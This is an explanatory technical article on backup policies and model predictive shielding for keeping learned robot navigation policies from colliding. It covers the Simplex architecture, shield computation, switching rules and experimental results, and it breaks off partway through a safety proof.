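# Backup policies and model predictive shielding for reinforcement-learning navigation

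## A learned navigation policy with a second controller behind it

Backup policies and model predictive shielding are methods for keeping a robot from hitting things while a neural network steers it. The network is a learned policy, a controller that maps the robot's observations to actions and learned to do so by trial and error, usually in simulation. Such policies can move a robot quickly through clutter, but their training does not guarantee that they will avoid collisions. Engineers therefore add a second, trusted controller, called the backup policy, and a switching rule that decides at each step which controller acts. Together, the backup policy and the switching rule form a shield. Shields differ mainly in their switching rules. Some hand control to the backup policy when a simple measure of danger, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, crosses a threshold. Model predictive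 shielding instead uses simulation to check whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe after the learned policy's next action.

### What the robot learns, and what a penalty for crashing does

A wheeled robot has to cross a furnished room to reach a door. Its state is its position, heading and speed, and the positions of the furniture. Several times a second it takes an action, which in this example is a forward speed and a turning rate. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or to every observation if the sensors show only part of the state. After each action the robot receives a reward, a number chosen by the designer, such as −1 for every step and +100 for reaching the door. The return is the sum of these rewards over the run. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* as $R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where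 $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average over all possible random outcomes.

That objective doesn't include collisions, so designers usually add a penalty for them. The penalty still leaves some collisions in place, as a simple example without discounting shows. Suppose a gap between table and wall gets the robot to the door in 20 steps, and a detour takes 30. The detour returns 100 − 30 = 70. The gap returns 80 if all goes well, but with probability $p$ the robot clips the table after ten steps, which ends the run and incurs a penalty of 100, for a return of −110. The expected return of the gap is then 80 − 190$p$, which is higher than the detour's whenever $p$ is below about 5%. If the penalty is raised tenfold, to 1,000,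 the gap is still better whenever $p$ is below about 0.9%. A larger penalty lowers the tolerated risk but never to zero, because the objective trades crashes against time at a fixed rate.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) offers a theoretical reply to this, proving that in a system without randomness, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller safe from every state in which failure is still avoidable. Without randomness, a route either ends in a crash or does not, so there is no small crash probability $p$ to accept in exchange for reward. But the theorem applies to the exact optimum, which a neural network only approximates. The smallest sufficient penalty is also often impossible to compute, and according to the paper, an arbitrarily large one may make the robot explore poorly during training.

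Experiments show that a small collision penalty can leave many collisions, while a large one can keep a robot from doing its task. For RING, an indoor navigation policy that works across many robot bodies, *The One RING* (2024) reports that a small penalty cut the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03%. The share of runs without any collision rose from 46.90% to 60.57%, so about four runs in ten still had at least one. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a robot had to press a button. With a greatly increased collision penalty, an existing learning method produced policies that never touched the button, and the return fell to nearly zero.

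A policy can also fail because the world differs from the one in which it trained. Training adjusts the network's outputs only for the kinds of situation it encounters, and nothing constrains what the network does elsewhere. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation* (2022) notes that learned navigation systems may not generalise to unseen environments and that most learning approaches lack safety guarantees, and lists these among the main obstacles to real use. A heavier penalty does not obviously help here either. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), policies trained around obstacles with a radius of 3 cm were tested on obstacles with a radius of 5.5 cm, and could not observe the size. With the default penalty, one training run in 30 kept a safe success rate of at least 50%. With a penalty of 5, one run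 in ten did, which the paper treats as no real difference. It compared only those two penalty values in full, so a larger one might do better.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea of guarding a controller that can't be fully trusted predates its use with neural networks. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) proposed it for software in general, when many engineers believed that the way to make software robust was to write several different versions of the same program. His alternative, which became known as the Simplex architecture, switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one. According to *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), by his student Crenshaw, the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

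In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still run the fast program, as long as it can only rearrange the list, and then quickly check that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program has bugs.

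Control is harder to check than sorting because nobody can tell whether a steering command is "correct" by looking at it. But a monitor can often determine whether the command would keep the system within the region that the simple controller can stabilise. Simplex rejects the command if it might lead outside that region and otherwise lets it through. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope in which the secondary one is stable.

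A rough model in the University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which are based on Sha's slides, shows why a simple backup can be better than a second sophisticated one. In the model, the probability that a program runs without failure for a time $t$ is $e^{-kCt/E}$, where $C$ is its complexity, $E$ is the effort spent on it and $k$ is a constant. A component that fails on average once in ten years has a 22% chance of still working after 15 years. Three such components that decide by majority have only a 13% chance, because by then most of them have probably failed. One such component with a backup a tenth as complex has an 89% chance, if the two fail independently and the switch between them always works correctly, which are strong assumptions.

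A proof of safety has to cover the backup policy and the switching rule, but not the robot's neural network, whose behaviour over all possible observations is far harder to analyse. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace the network without invalidating the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) makes no assumptions about the learned policy.

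The surrounding software still needs checking. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault they have decided to allow for. A sound braking routine is of little use if the network has frozen the computer it runs on. The proof also covers only safety, so a robot that stands in the doorway forever under its backup policy still satisfies it.

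### Shields computed in advance

Shielding came into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. In a paper presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues start with a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the robot never touches a wall". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that covers everything the real environment might do.

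An algorithm computes the shield from these before the robot moves, by solving a game between the robot and its environment. It first marks every state that violates the specification. Then it marks every state from which the environment can force the robot into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. In every unmarked state, the robot has at least one action that keeps it in unmarked states, and the shield permits exactly these actions. The shield can sit in front of the learner and give it a list of permitted actions, or sit behind it and replace a forbidden action with a permitted one.

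The backward computation lets the shield block an action well before it would cause a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a controller fills a 100-litre tank through a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds and can let in up to two litres a second. The shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. Similarly, a robot that is one step from hitting a wall may already be moving too fast to stop.

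Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive around a block, with a penalty and a restart after each crash. The unshielded learner improved steadily but was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one never crashed. Some of the late crashes may have come from random actions the learner kept taking to explore, so the comparison may slightly overstate the shield's benefit.

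The shield for this car took two seconds to compute. However, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions, because the analysis has to cover every combination of values. A robot described by two coordinates, a heading and a speed, with 100 values for each, has 100 million states. Adding one pedestrian, whose position and velocity take another four numbers, raises the total to 10 million billion, while current methods can handle only billions. Unknown rooms also enlarge the state space, even without pedestrians, because a shield that works in them must treat the positions of the obstacles as part of the state, as Bastani points out. Coarser models have fewer states, but they tend to make the shield forbid safe actions.

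Checking during operation avoids most of this work, since the robot is only in one state at a time. Könighofer and colleagues use the time between two decisions to analyse only the states the robot could reach soon, and compute how likely each available action is to end in a violation. Bastani's model predictive shielding checks only the action that the learned policy proposes, by simulating the backup policy from the state that action would lead to. The computing time per step then grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps (the horizon) rather than exponentially with the dimension of the state. However, the robot must finish the check before every action.

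Several of the same researchers recently reviewed the field in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an article in *Communications of the ACM*. They observe that researchers first applied shields in computer games and have only recently turned to robotics and autonomous driving. Their own demonstrations use drones in small grid worlds. They also stress that a shield's guarantee always depends on its model. If the model omits something that matters for safety, or a vision system mistakes an obstacle for open floor, the shield will not prevent the collision.

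### Three different claims about safety

Writers on robot navigation often call a robot "safe" without specifying which of three meanings they intend. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, provide terms for distinguishing them. They express a safety requirement as a function $c$ of the state, the action and random disturbances, with $c \le 0$ whenever the robot meets the requirement. For the robot in the room, $c$ could be the smallest permitted distance to an obstacle minus the actual distance.

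The weakest claim is that collisions are fewer on average. Training encourages $c \le 0$ by penalizing violations or limiting their expected total over a run, but any single run may still end in a crash. The RING result is of this type, as is every comparison of crash rates with and without a safety measure.

A stronger claim bounds the probability of a collision: $\Pr(c \le 0) \ge p$ at every step, for a stated $p$. A bound on each decision does not bound the risk over the whole journey, as an example in the 2025 article by Könighofer and colleagues shows. A robot makes four decisions in a row, each between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the specification allows a total risk of 10%. A shield that permits any action after which the robot could still keep its future risk within 10% will allow the risky action every time, since the robot could always behave harmlessly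 from then on. A policy that takes the risky action at all four decisions ends in disaster 34% of the time. Shields that account for the risk already taken avoid this, but they are harder to compute and more conservative.

The strongest claim is that no collision occurs under stated assumptions, meaning that $c \le 0$ at every step for every disturbance the model admits. Bastani proves such a guarantee for model predictive shielding, assuming that the designer knows the robot's dynamics exactly, that these dynamics are deterministic, that the robot perceives obstacles accurately, and that it starts in a state from which the backup policy keeps it safe indefinitely. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends guarantees this strict where a single violation would be catastrophic, and suggests combining them with penalties during training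 so that the learned policy seldom proposes actions the shield must reject.

Test results cannot turn one of these claims into another. If a robot completes 1,000 independent runs without a crash, we can be 95% confident that its crash rate is below about 0.3% per run in rooms like those in the test. A proof gives no crash rate for a robot whose brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

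## Handing control to a conventional controller when an obstacle is close

The simplest switching rule compares one measurement, often the shortest distance in the robot's latest laser scan, with a fixed threshold. The comparison takes almost no computing time and needs no model of how the robot moves. In most such systems the backup policy is a conventional controller, which engineers design by hand instead of training. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, count this kind of switching among three ways to combine learned and conventional controllers while a robot is running. In the other two, both controllers contribute all the time. The conventional planner either sets a long-range route for the learned policy to follow or corrects the learned policy's commands.

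### The usual fallbacks

The crudest fallback is to stop. If the robot brakes early enough, it won't run into furniture, but a person can still walk into the robot. Backing away gives it some room, but a robot with only a forward-facing scanner can't detect what is behind it.

A PID controller steers a robot towards a goal using the current error (such as the angle between the robot's heading and the goal), the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. It drives straight and settles neatly on the target, but it does not account for obstacles, so it is useful only when the path is clear.

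The dynamic window approach, or DWA, does take account of them. In the method that Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) present in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, the robot considers the combinations of forward speed and turning rate that it can reach within a short time. It discards any that would leave it unable to stop safely. If the robot brakes at a deceleration $a$ and an obstacle lies at distance $d$ along its path, its speed must be at most $\sqrt{2ad}$. The robot then scores the remaining combinations on progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle, and carries out the best one. The robot RHINO used this method to drive among people at up to 95 cm/s. Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, call DWA safe by construction, but note that examples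 can be constructed in which the robot never reaches its goal.

Other methods are designed for neighbours that move. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision with a given neighbour, and the robot picks a velocity outside all such sets. If two robots both do this, each may swerve, detect that the way is clear, swerve back and start again. Reciprocal velocity obstacles reduce this oscillation by assuming that each robot does part of the avoiding. The best-known version is ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which gives a sufficient condition for many robots to avoid one another in the near future. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ORCA assumes perfect knowledge of the neighbours' positions, velocities and shapes. It also assumes that robots can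 immediately move in any direction. A variant called NH-ORCA adapts it to ordinary wheeled robots by treating each one as slightly larger than it is, to allow for errors in following the commanded velocity.

### Three situations, three controllers

Fan and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to let many robots share a floor without communicating. The policy takes as input the last three scans from a front-facing laser, the direction and distance of the goal, and the robot's velocity. Ten times a second, it outputs a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning rate. In training, it received a reward of 15 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 15 for a collision.

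The policy worked well in crowds but surprisingly poorly in simple settings, where it crossed empty floors in curves and sometimes wandered around a goal it had almost reached. It also collided more often on real robots than in simulation. The researchers partly blame the training method, in which the policy samples its actions at random from a distribution and so almost never produces a perfectly straight path to learn from.

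Their remedy sorts the robot's surroundings into three situations, using two radii, $r_{\text{safe}}$ and the smaller $r_{\text{risk}}$. With $d$ as the distance to the nearest obstacle and $g$ as the distance to the goal, the robot runs these tests at each step:

1. If $d > r_{\text{safe}}$ or $d > g$, the situation is simple, and a PID controller drives to the goal.
2. Otherwise, if $d \le r_{\text{risk}}$, the situation is an emergency, and a "safe policy" takes over.
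3. In all remaining cases the situation is complex, and the learned policy acts.

The order matters. A robot whose goal is closer than any obstacle drives straight to it even inside the emergency radius, which is reasonable as long as nothing moves into the gap. (The paper's table gives 0.1 for $r_{\text{safe}}$ and 0.8 for $r_{\text{risk}}$. The two have almost certainly been swapped, since with the values as printed the learned policy would never act.)

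The "safe policy" commands a stop if the robot is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Below that speed, the same learned network steers, rather than one of the conventional methods. The controller divides all laser distances by 1.25, so that an obstacle 50 cm away appears to be 40 cm away, and limits the resulting speed to 0.5 m/s. The backup policy is therefore a more cautious version of the learned policy, and if the network misjudges some type of object, it may well misjudge it in an emergency too. The Simplex argument does not apply here because it relies on a backup policy that does not contain the network.

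Fan and colleagues set both radii by hand. They would have preferred to learn the switching rule too, but found it hard to guarantee that a learned rule would recognise emergencies reliably.

In the main test, robots start evenly spaced around a circle and all cross to the opposite side. A robot succeeds if it arrives within the time limit without a collision. With 4 robots, NH-ORCA, the learned policy and the hybrid all succeeded every time. With 20 robots, the success rate was 78% for NH-ORCA, 98.3% for the learned policy and 100% for the hybrid. NH-ORCA did worst even though it received the true position and velocity of every robot, while the other two had only their own laser scans. It was also slower, with robots taking on average 1.8 seconds longer than an unobstructed straight run, compared with about 0.8 seconds for the learned policy and 0.7 for the hybrid. The hybrid adds both the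 PID controller and the emergency behaviour to the learned policy, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

The researchers put between 20 and 60 robots in a square 7 metres wide, and all methods failed more often as the density rose. The hybrid had the lowest collision rate, but at about one robot per square metre it got stuck slightly more often than the learned policy alone. The researchers' explanation is that the learned policy tends to drive into its neighbours in tight spots, while the hybrid slows down and sometimes can't get out again, so some robots that would have collided get stuck instead.

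On real hardware, the hybrid ran in a mock warehouse for more than thirty minutes without a fault. It also steered several types of robot through a canteen, a farmers' market and an outdoor street, although one of the robots tended to speed up and brake abruptly among dense obstacles.

### The conventional controller may be the more dangerous one

NH-ORCA's 78% result and later comparisons are reasons to doubt that the hand-designed controller is safer than the neural network.

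Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, tested several controllers on the same 90 tasks in a simulated hospital with walking people. ORCA collided in 65.6% of the tasks, DWA in 15.6%, and the researchers' own learned policy, without any backup, in 25.6%. DWA was safer than the learned policy but ran out of time in a third of the tasks. A third conventional method, which simulates many random short trajectories and favours the best, collided in only 3.3% but ran out of time in 61.1%. These figures may be somewhat unfair to the conventional methods, because the researchers did not tune them for the benchmark and counted any approach to within about 10 cm as a collision, which penalises methods that pass close by. Learned policies were not reliably safe either, since an older one collided in 61.1% of the tasks.

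*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Collision-Free Locomotion of an Underactuated Biped* (2026) reports a similar ranking for a two-legged robot among moving obstacles, with 100 trials per method. Two planners that search for a complete route, A\* and RRT\*, collided in 20% and 32% of trials. A potential-field method, which steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it, collided in 45%. The learned policy succeeded in 88%, so it collided in at most 12%.

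The same kind of conventional method can do very well with good information. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, a potential-field planner that knew the exact position and size of every obstacle never collided and reached 90% of its goals. The learned policies, which could not observe the obstacles, collided in up to 5.3% of runs at the largest obstacle size. But a conventional controller's safety depends on its assumptions, which are more likely to fail in an emergency. ORCA, for example, assumes that neighbours will do their share of the avoiding, which a pedestrian looking at a phone will not do.

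*Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) reverses these roles. It uses DWA by default because DWA is robust and moves the robot smoothly, and it switches to the learned policy when an unexpected obstacle appears on the path.

Two controllers that perform poorly alone can work well together. Hatch, Mern and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Obstacle Avoidance Using a Monocular Camera*, flew a simulated drone along a 100-metre street past six parked cars placed at random across the road. Raising the learned policy's crash penalty from 20 to 30 and then 40 left the collision rate at about 18%, so they trained a separate network to predict the probability of a collision within the next second. Whenever that probability exceeded 50%, a hand-written rule steered the drone around the obstacle and then returned control to the learned policy.

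Over 1,000 flights, the learned policy alone collided in 17.2%, a drone that flew straight ahead until the rule took over collided in 24.5%, and the learned policy combined with the rule collided in 1.8%. Successful flights with the combination took about 44 seconds on average, compared with 33 for the learned policy alone and 62 for straight flight with the rule. With A\* as the fallback instead of the rule, the combination collided in 5.5% of flights, probably because A\* planned on a map made from noisy depth estimates and passed too close to the cars. The rule relied very little on those estimates.

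Some of the remaining crashes happened while the learned policy was flying, and the vast majority of these came just after it had regained control. Often the rule had steered the drone nearly past a car, and the learned policy then hit the car's corner. Almost no crashes occurred because the predictor failed to trigger, so deciding when to return control was harder in this system than deciding when to take it.

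### Why a fixed distance guarantees nothing

A robot braking from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. For example, $a$ might be 2 m/s², with a switching rule that starts braking when an obstacle is 0.5 m away.

A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.25 m to stop, so a rule that hands over control within a fixed 0.5 m radius of an obstacle rejects many safe actions. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1 m to stop, so switching at 0.5 m is too late and the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

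Even with a larger radius of 1 m, a robot travelling at 2 m/s can stop in time only if it reacts instantly. If it reads its sensors ten times a second, it may travel another 0.2 m before it notices the obstacle. In the middle of a 90 cm doorway, both posts are 45 cm away, so either radius would prevent the learned policy from driving through at any speed. Distance alone also does not distinguish a wall the robot is driving along from one it is driving towards.

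Switching by distance can be proven safe, but the proof depends on what the backup policy does after the switch. In *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021), the avoidance controller keeps the vehicle at a constant distance from the obstacle while moving around it. If the vehicle switches to this controller far enough away, it cannot hit the obstacle. The designer has to derive the switching distance from how the vehicle moves under the backup policy. Model predictive shielding doesn't need a switching distance because it simulates the backup policy.

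### A radius that grows with speed

A simpler improvement is to make the radius depend on the robot's speed. Goldsztejn and Brafman (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, do this with two fuzzy rules, which make the radius big when the speed is high and small when it is low. In fuzzy logic a speed can be partly high and partly low, so the radius changes gradually. "Low" and "high" speeds are defined by bell-shaped curves centred on 0 and 1.5 m/s, and "small" and "big" radii by curves centred on 0 and 1.3 m.

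The widths of these curves determine how early the switching rule, called the supervisor, intervenes. A genetic algorithm chose them by trying 16 sets of widths in each of 16 generations, in a simulated hospital with moving people. It favoured sets that produced few switches and few critical situations, in which the robot came within 30 cm of an obstacle. This balances safety against interruptions directly, but uses observed runs rather than the robot's braking distance. At 1.5 m/s, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.56 m to stop, so a radius near 1.3 m would leave it plenty of room. A robot with much weaker brakes would need retuning.

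Inside the radius, a path follower steers the robot at a constant 0.5 m/s towards a waypoint 30 cm ahead, on a route that a version of A\* has planned around the fixed obstacles. Goldsztejn and Brafman consider this safe because the route avoids those obstacles and the low speed gives people time to adapt to the robot and the planner time to adapt to people. Separately, the robot backs away whenever anything is closer than 30 cm.

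DWA also guided the learned policy's training, which penalized actions far from DWA's. In simulation, the learned policy alone had a critical-situation rate of 11.4%, and the supervisor cut this to 3.5% without lengthening the runs. DWA alone had a rate of 4.8%, with an uncertainty of 3.3 percentage points, so the test does not show that the combination is safer than DWA. Because critical situations still occurred and the system relies on people to adapt, the results support a claim of fewer dangerous moments on average rather than the paper's claim of guaranteed safety.

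The researchers also made 18 runs with a real robot in university corridors and halls, nine with DWA and nine with the supervised policy. A person had to take over an average of 1.3 times per run with DWA and 0.2 times with the supervised policy. Observers were dissatisfied 13.6% of the time with DWA and 4.7% with the supervised policy. The supervised robot took slightly longer, 36 seconds against 33, and tended to oscillate because control kept switching back and forth.

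### Learned risk scores and two thresholds

A rule based on distance and speed still ignores where the obstacle is going and what the learned policy will do next. A trigger could also use the policy's own outputs, for instance by switching when they suggest uncertainty. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested such signals on robots that follow route instructions given in words. It scored each signal on how reliably it ranked steps before a collision as more dangerous than harmless steps, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Signals from the policies' outputs scored between 0.30 and 0.67, and the signals that worked differed between policies. For first contacts, where the robot had not already bumped into something, measured depth scored 0.71 to 0.85 and the policy signals 0.48 to 0.65. This favours triggers based on geometry, though depth measurements missed some boundaries that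 had no visible surface.

Another option is to train a separate network to estimate the danger, as Hatch and colleagues did. *SEVI* (2026) adds a second threshold for that network's uncertainty. A learned recovery policy takes over if the proposed action looks risky, or if the network was trained on too few similar actions to give a reliable estimate. The recovery policy hands control back as soon as the proposed actions pass both tests.

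Feng and colleagues use both a learned trigger and a learned backup policy. After training the navigation policy, they freeze it and run it for 50,000 simulated episodes to train a second network, which estimates from the robot's current observation whether the policy will collide within the next four seconds. The observation includes a map of the surroundings that shows where nearby people are heading and how uncertain that is. It also includes the robot's latest speed and turning rate, so the estimated risk can be high for a fast robot and low for a slow one in the same place.

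The score is not a calibrated probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of collision. The researchers chose the threshold by its performance on separate test episodes. Among thresholds that caught at least 90% of the dangerous cases and gave at least half a second of warning on average, they preferred those with fewer false alarms. They chose 0.634, which caught 90.0% of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 1.14% of the harmless ones.

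A third network, the recovery policy, takes over at this point. Training rewards it for lowering the risk score and for eventual arrival, and penalizes it if the learned policy collides or runs out of time after regaining control. This penalty addresses the failure that Hatch and colleagues saw.

The learned policy regains control only when the score has fallen to 0.317, half the 0.634 that triggers recovery. Between the two thresholds, the policy in control stays in control. Engineers call this hysteresis, and a household thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. Suppose the score in successive steps is 0.60, 0.64, 0.61, 0.65, 0.40 and 0.30. With a single threshold at 0.634, control would change hands four times. With both thresholds it changes twice, at 0.64 and at 0.30. However, the recovery policy also keeps control for longer, including during some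 steps that the learned policy might have handled adequately.

In the simulated hospital, adding recovery cut the collision rate from 25.6% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 68.9% to 76.7%, but timeouts rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. The researchers then tested the system on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, in corridors, offices and reception areas it had not encountered before, with 24 runs for each version. The robot collided in five runs without recovery and in one with it. Three runs with recovery exceeded the 45-second limit, compared with none without it, although the robot eventually reached its goal in all three. With so few runs, the difference in collisions could be due to chance.

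Feng and colleagues state that their safety improvements are empirical and have no formal guarantee. One weakness they name is that the risk network learned only from situations the original policy had led the robot into. The recovery policy can lead it into different situations, where the score used to decide when to hand back control may be wrong.

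## How model predictive shielding decides which controller acts

Model predictive shielding uses simulation to check whether the backup policy could still keep the robot safe after the learned policy's next action, instead of estimating danger with a learned score. Bastani circulated this method in 2019 and published it at the American Control Conference in 2021.

### Safe, invariant and recoverable states

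The simulation needs a model of how the robot moves. Let $f(x, u)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $u$ in state $x$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy and $\pi_b$ the backup policy. The method relies on three sets of states, which are easiest to picture for a robot driving straight at a wall. This robot's state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and its backup policy is to brake as hard as possible.

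A state is safe if it violates no safety requirement at that moment. For this robot, the set of safe states $\mathcal{S}$ contains every state with $d > 0$, including one where the robot is 5 cm from the wall and moving at 2 m/s.

An invariant set $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of safe states that the robot, once inside, never leaves while it follows the backup policy. In symbols, $\mathcal{I} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$, and $f(x, \pi_b(x)) \in \mathcal{I}$ for every $x \in \mathcal{I}$. Here $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states with $d > 0$ and $v = 0$, because a stopped robot with its brakes on stays stopped.

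A recoverable state is one from which the backup policy reaches the invariant set within a fixed number of steps, passing only through safe states. To make this exact, start at $x_0 = x$ and let the backup policy choose every action, so that $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_b(x_i))$. The state $x$ is recoverable if

$$x_t \in \mathcal{I} \quad \text{and} \quad x_0, \dots, x_t \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for some } t \in \{0, 1, \dots, N-1\}.$$

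Here $N$ is the horizon and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of recoverable states. If the robot brakes at a deceleration $b$ and the horizon is long enough, the recoverable states are exactly those with $d > v^2/2b$. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s², $d$ must be more than 1 m. Every state in $\mathcal{I}$ is recoverable, and every recoverable state is safe.

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the backup policy as well as on the robot. Suppose a pillar stands 80 cm ahead of a robot moving at 2 m/s. The robot can't stop in time but might be able to swerve. If its backup policy only brakes, the state is not recoverable, and the shield will keep the robot out of it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review of these methods, lists a poor backup policy among the causes of unnecessary interventions.

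### The algorithm

At each step the robot is in some state $x$ and the shield does the following:

1. It computes the learned policy's action $\hat\pi(x)$ and predicts the state $x' = f(x, \hat\pi(x))$ to which that action would lead.
2. If $x'$ is in the invariant set, it accepts the action.
3. If $x'$ is not a safe state, it rejects the action.
4. If neither applies, it simulates one step of the backup policy, replacing $x'$ with $f(x', \pi_b(x'))$, and returns to line 2. Once it has examined $N$ states without reaching a decision, it rejects the action.
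5. If it has accepted the action, the robot carries out $\hat\pi(x)$. Otherwise the robot carries out $\pi_b(x)$, the backup policy's action for the state it is really in.

Only line 1 involves the neural network. The simulation switches to the backup policy after one step, so the shield does not need to predict the network's later actions. The method therefore needs no assumptions about the learned policy.

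The shield tests the state after the learned action because testing the current state would not show whether the action is safe. For example, a robot 1.05 m from the wall at 2 m/s is in a recoverable state, but one more step at that speed would take it to an unrecoverable one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead defines a state as recoverable if the backup policy can rescue the robot after one step of the learned policy. The robot runs essentially the same simulation under either definition, but Goodall's applies "recoverable" to the state before the learned action rather than the state after it.

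When the simulation reaches the horizon without a result, line 4 rejects the action. A horizon that is too short therefore makes the shield more conservative but never less safe. If the robot acts every 0.1 s, each braking step slows it by 0.2 m/s. With $N = 10$, the shield examines ten states, with nine braking steps between them, and can confirm a stop only from speeds up to 1.8 m/s. It would reject any action that takes the robot above that speed, even in an empty hall. Goodall likewise notes that the horizon does not affect the safety proof, only the computing time and how restrictive the shield is.

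Each pass through lines 2 to 4 takes at most one backup action, one step of the model and two membership tests. There are at most $N$ passes, so the work per action is at most proportional to the horizon $N$. The simulation can end early if it reaches the invariant set or a collision. In Bastani's experiments, choosing an action took 26.0 ms with a horizon of 100 steps, compared with 0.2 ms for the learned policy alone. Kim and colleagues measured averages of 1.31 ms for a simple robot in a corridor and 2.64 ms for a car model with eight state variables. Their shields had 100 ms and 50 ms between decisions.

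For comparison, Bastani ran an existing method for proving in advance that a controller is safe. For a controller balancing a pole on a cart, a proof covering 25 steps took about 24 minutes. The time grew about a hundredfold between 10 and 20 steps, and Bastani extrapolated that a proof for 200 steps would take more than $10^{30}$ years.

### A robot driving at a wall

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s. It chooses an action every 0.1 s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s².

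If the robot accelerates for one step, it travels 20.5 cm and reaches 2.1 m/s. It then needs another $2.1^2/4 \approx 1.10$ m to stop, or about 1.31 m in total. The shield accepts the action at 1.40 m from the wall. At 1.30 m, the simulated robot hits the wall at about 0.17 m/s, so the shield rejects the action and the robot brakes. The horizon must allow for at least 11 braking steps, because the robot loses 0.2 m/s in each.

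At 1 m/s, the shield accepts the same acceleration as close as 0.41 m from the wall. If the robot is driving along the wall, the shield does not intervene.

After one braking step, the robot is 1.11 m from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s. Accelerating for one step and then braking to a stop would now take 1.09 m, so the shield accepts the action it rejected a tenth of a second earlier. The table shows the robot's motion starting 1.30 m from the wall.

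| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Room needed to accelerate once, then stop (m) | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.300 | 2.0 | 1.308 | backup policy |
| 0.1 | 1.110 | 1.8 | 1.088 | learned policy |
| 0.2 | 0.925 | 1.9 | 1.195 | backup policy |
| 0.3 | 0.745 | 1.7 | 0.985 | backup policy |

The pattern is easier to understand in terms of spare room, $s = d - v^2/2b$, which is the gap that would remain if the robot braked from now on. Braking leaves $s$ unchanged. One step of acceleration reduces it by $0.15v + 0.0075$ metres, with $v$ in m/s, so accelerating uses less room when the robot is slower. At 1.30 m the robot has 30 cm to spare, but accelerating would use 30.75 cm, so it brakes for one step. Accelerating would then use 27.75 cm, so the robot accelerates, which leaves it 2.25 cm. The backup policy then brakes for nine steps in a row, until the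 robot has slowed to 0.1 m/s. After stopping, the robot makes two short moves forward and ends up less than a centimetre from the wall.

A learned policy that keeps accelerating toward a wall is an extreme case, but the robot's final position shows that the shield enforces exactly the requirement the designer wrote, here $d > 0$. To keep the robot 10 cm away, the designer has to define safe states as those with $d > 0.1$.

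### The theorem and its proof

Under Bastani's theorem, a robot that starts in a recoverable state passes through only safe states while shielded, however long it runs. One version requires the robot to start inside the invariant set, which is a special case of starting in a recoverable state.

The proof shows by induction that the robot is in a recoverable state at every step. Safety follows because $\mathcal{R} \subseteq \mathcal{S}$. The first state $x_0$ is recoverable by assumption. Suppose that the state $x_t$ at step $t$ is recoverable.

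If the shield accepts the learned action, the next state is $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \hat\pi(x_t))$. This state is recoverable because the shield has just tested it.

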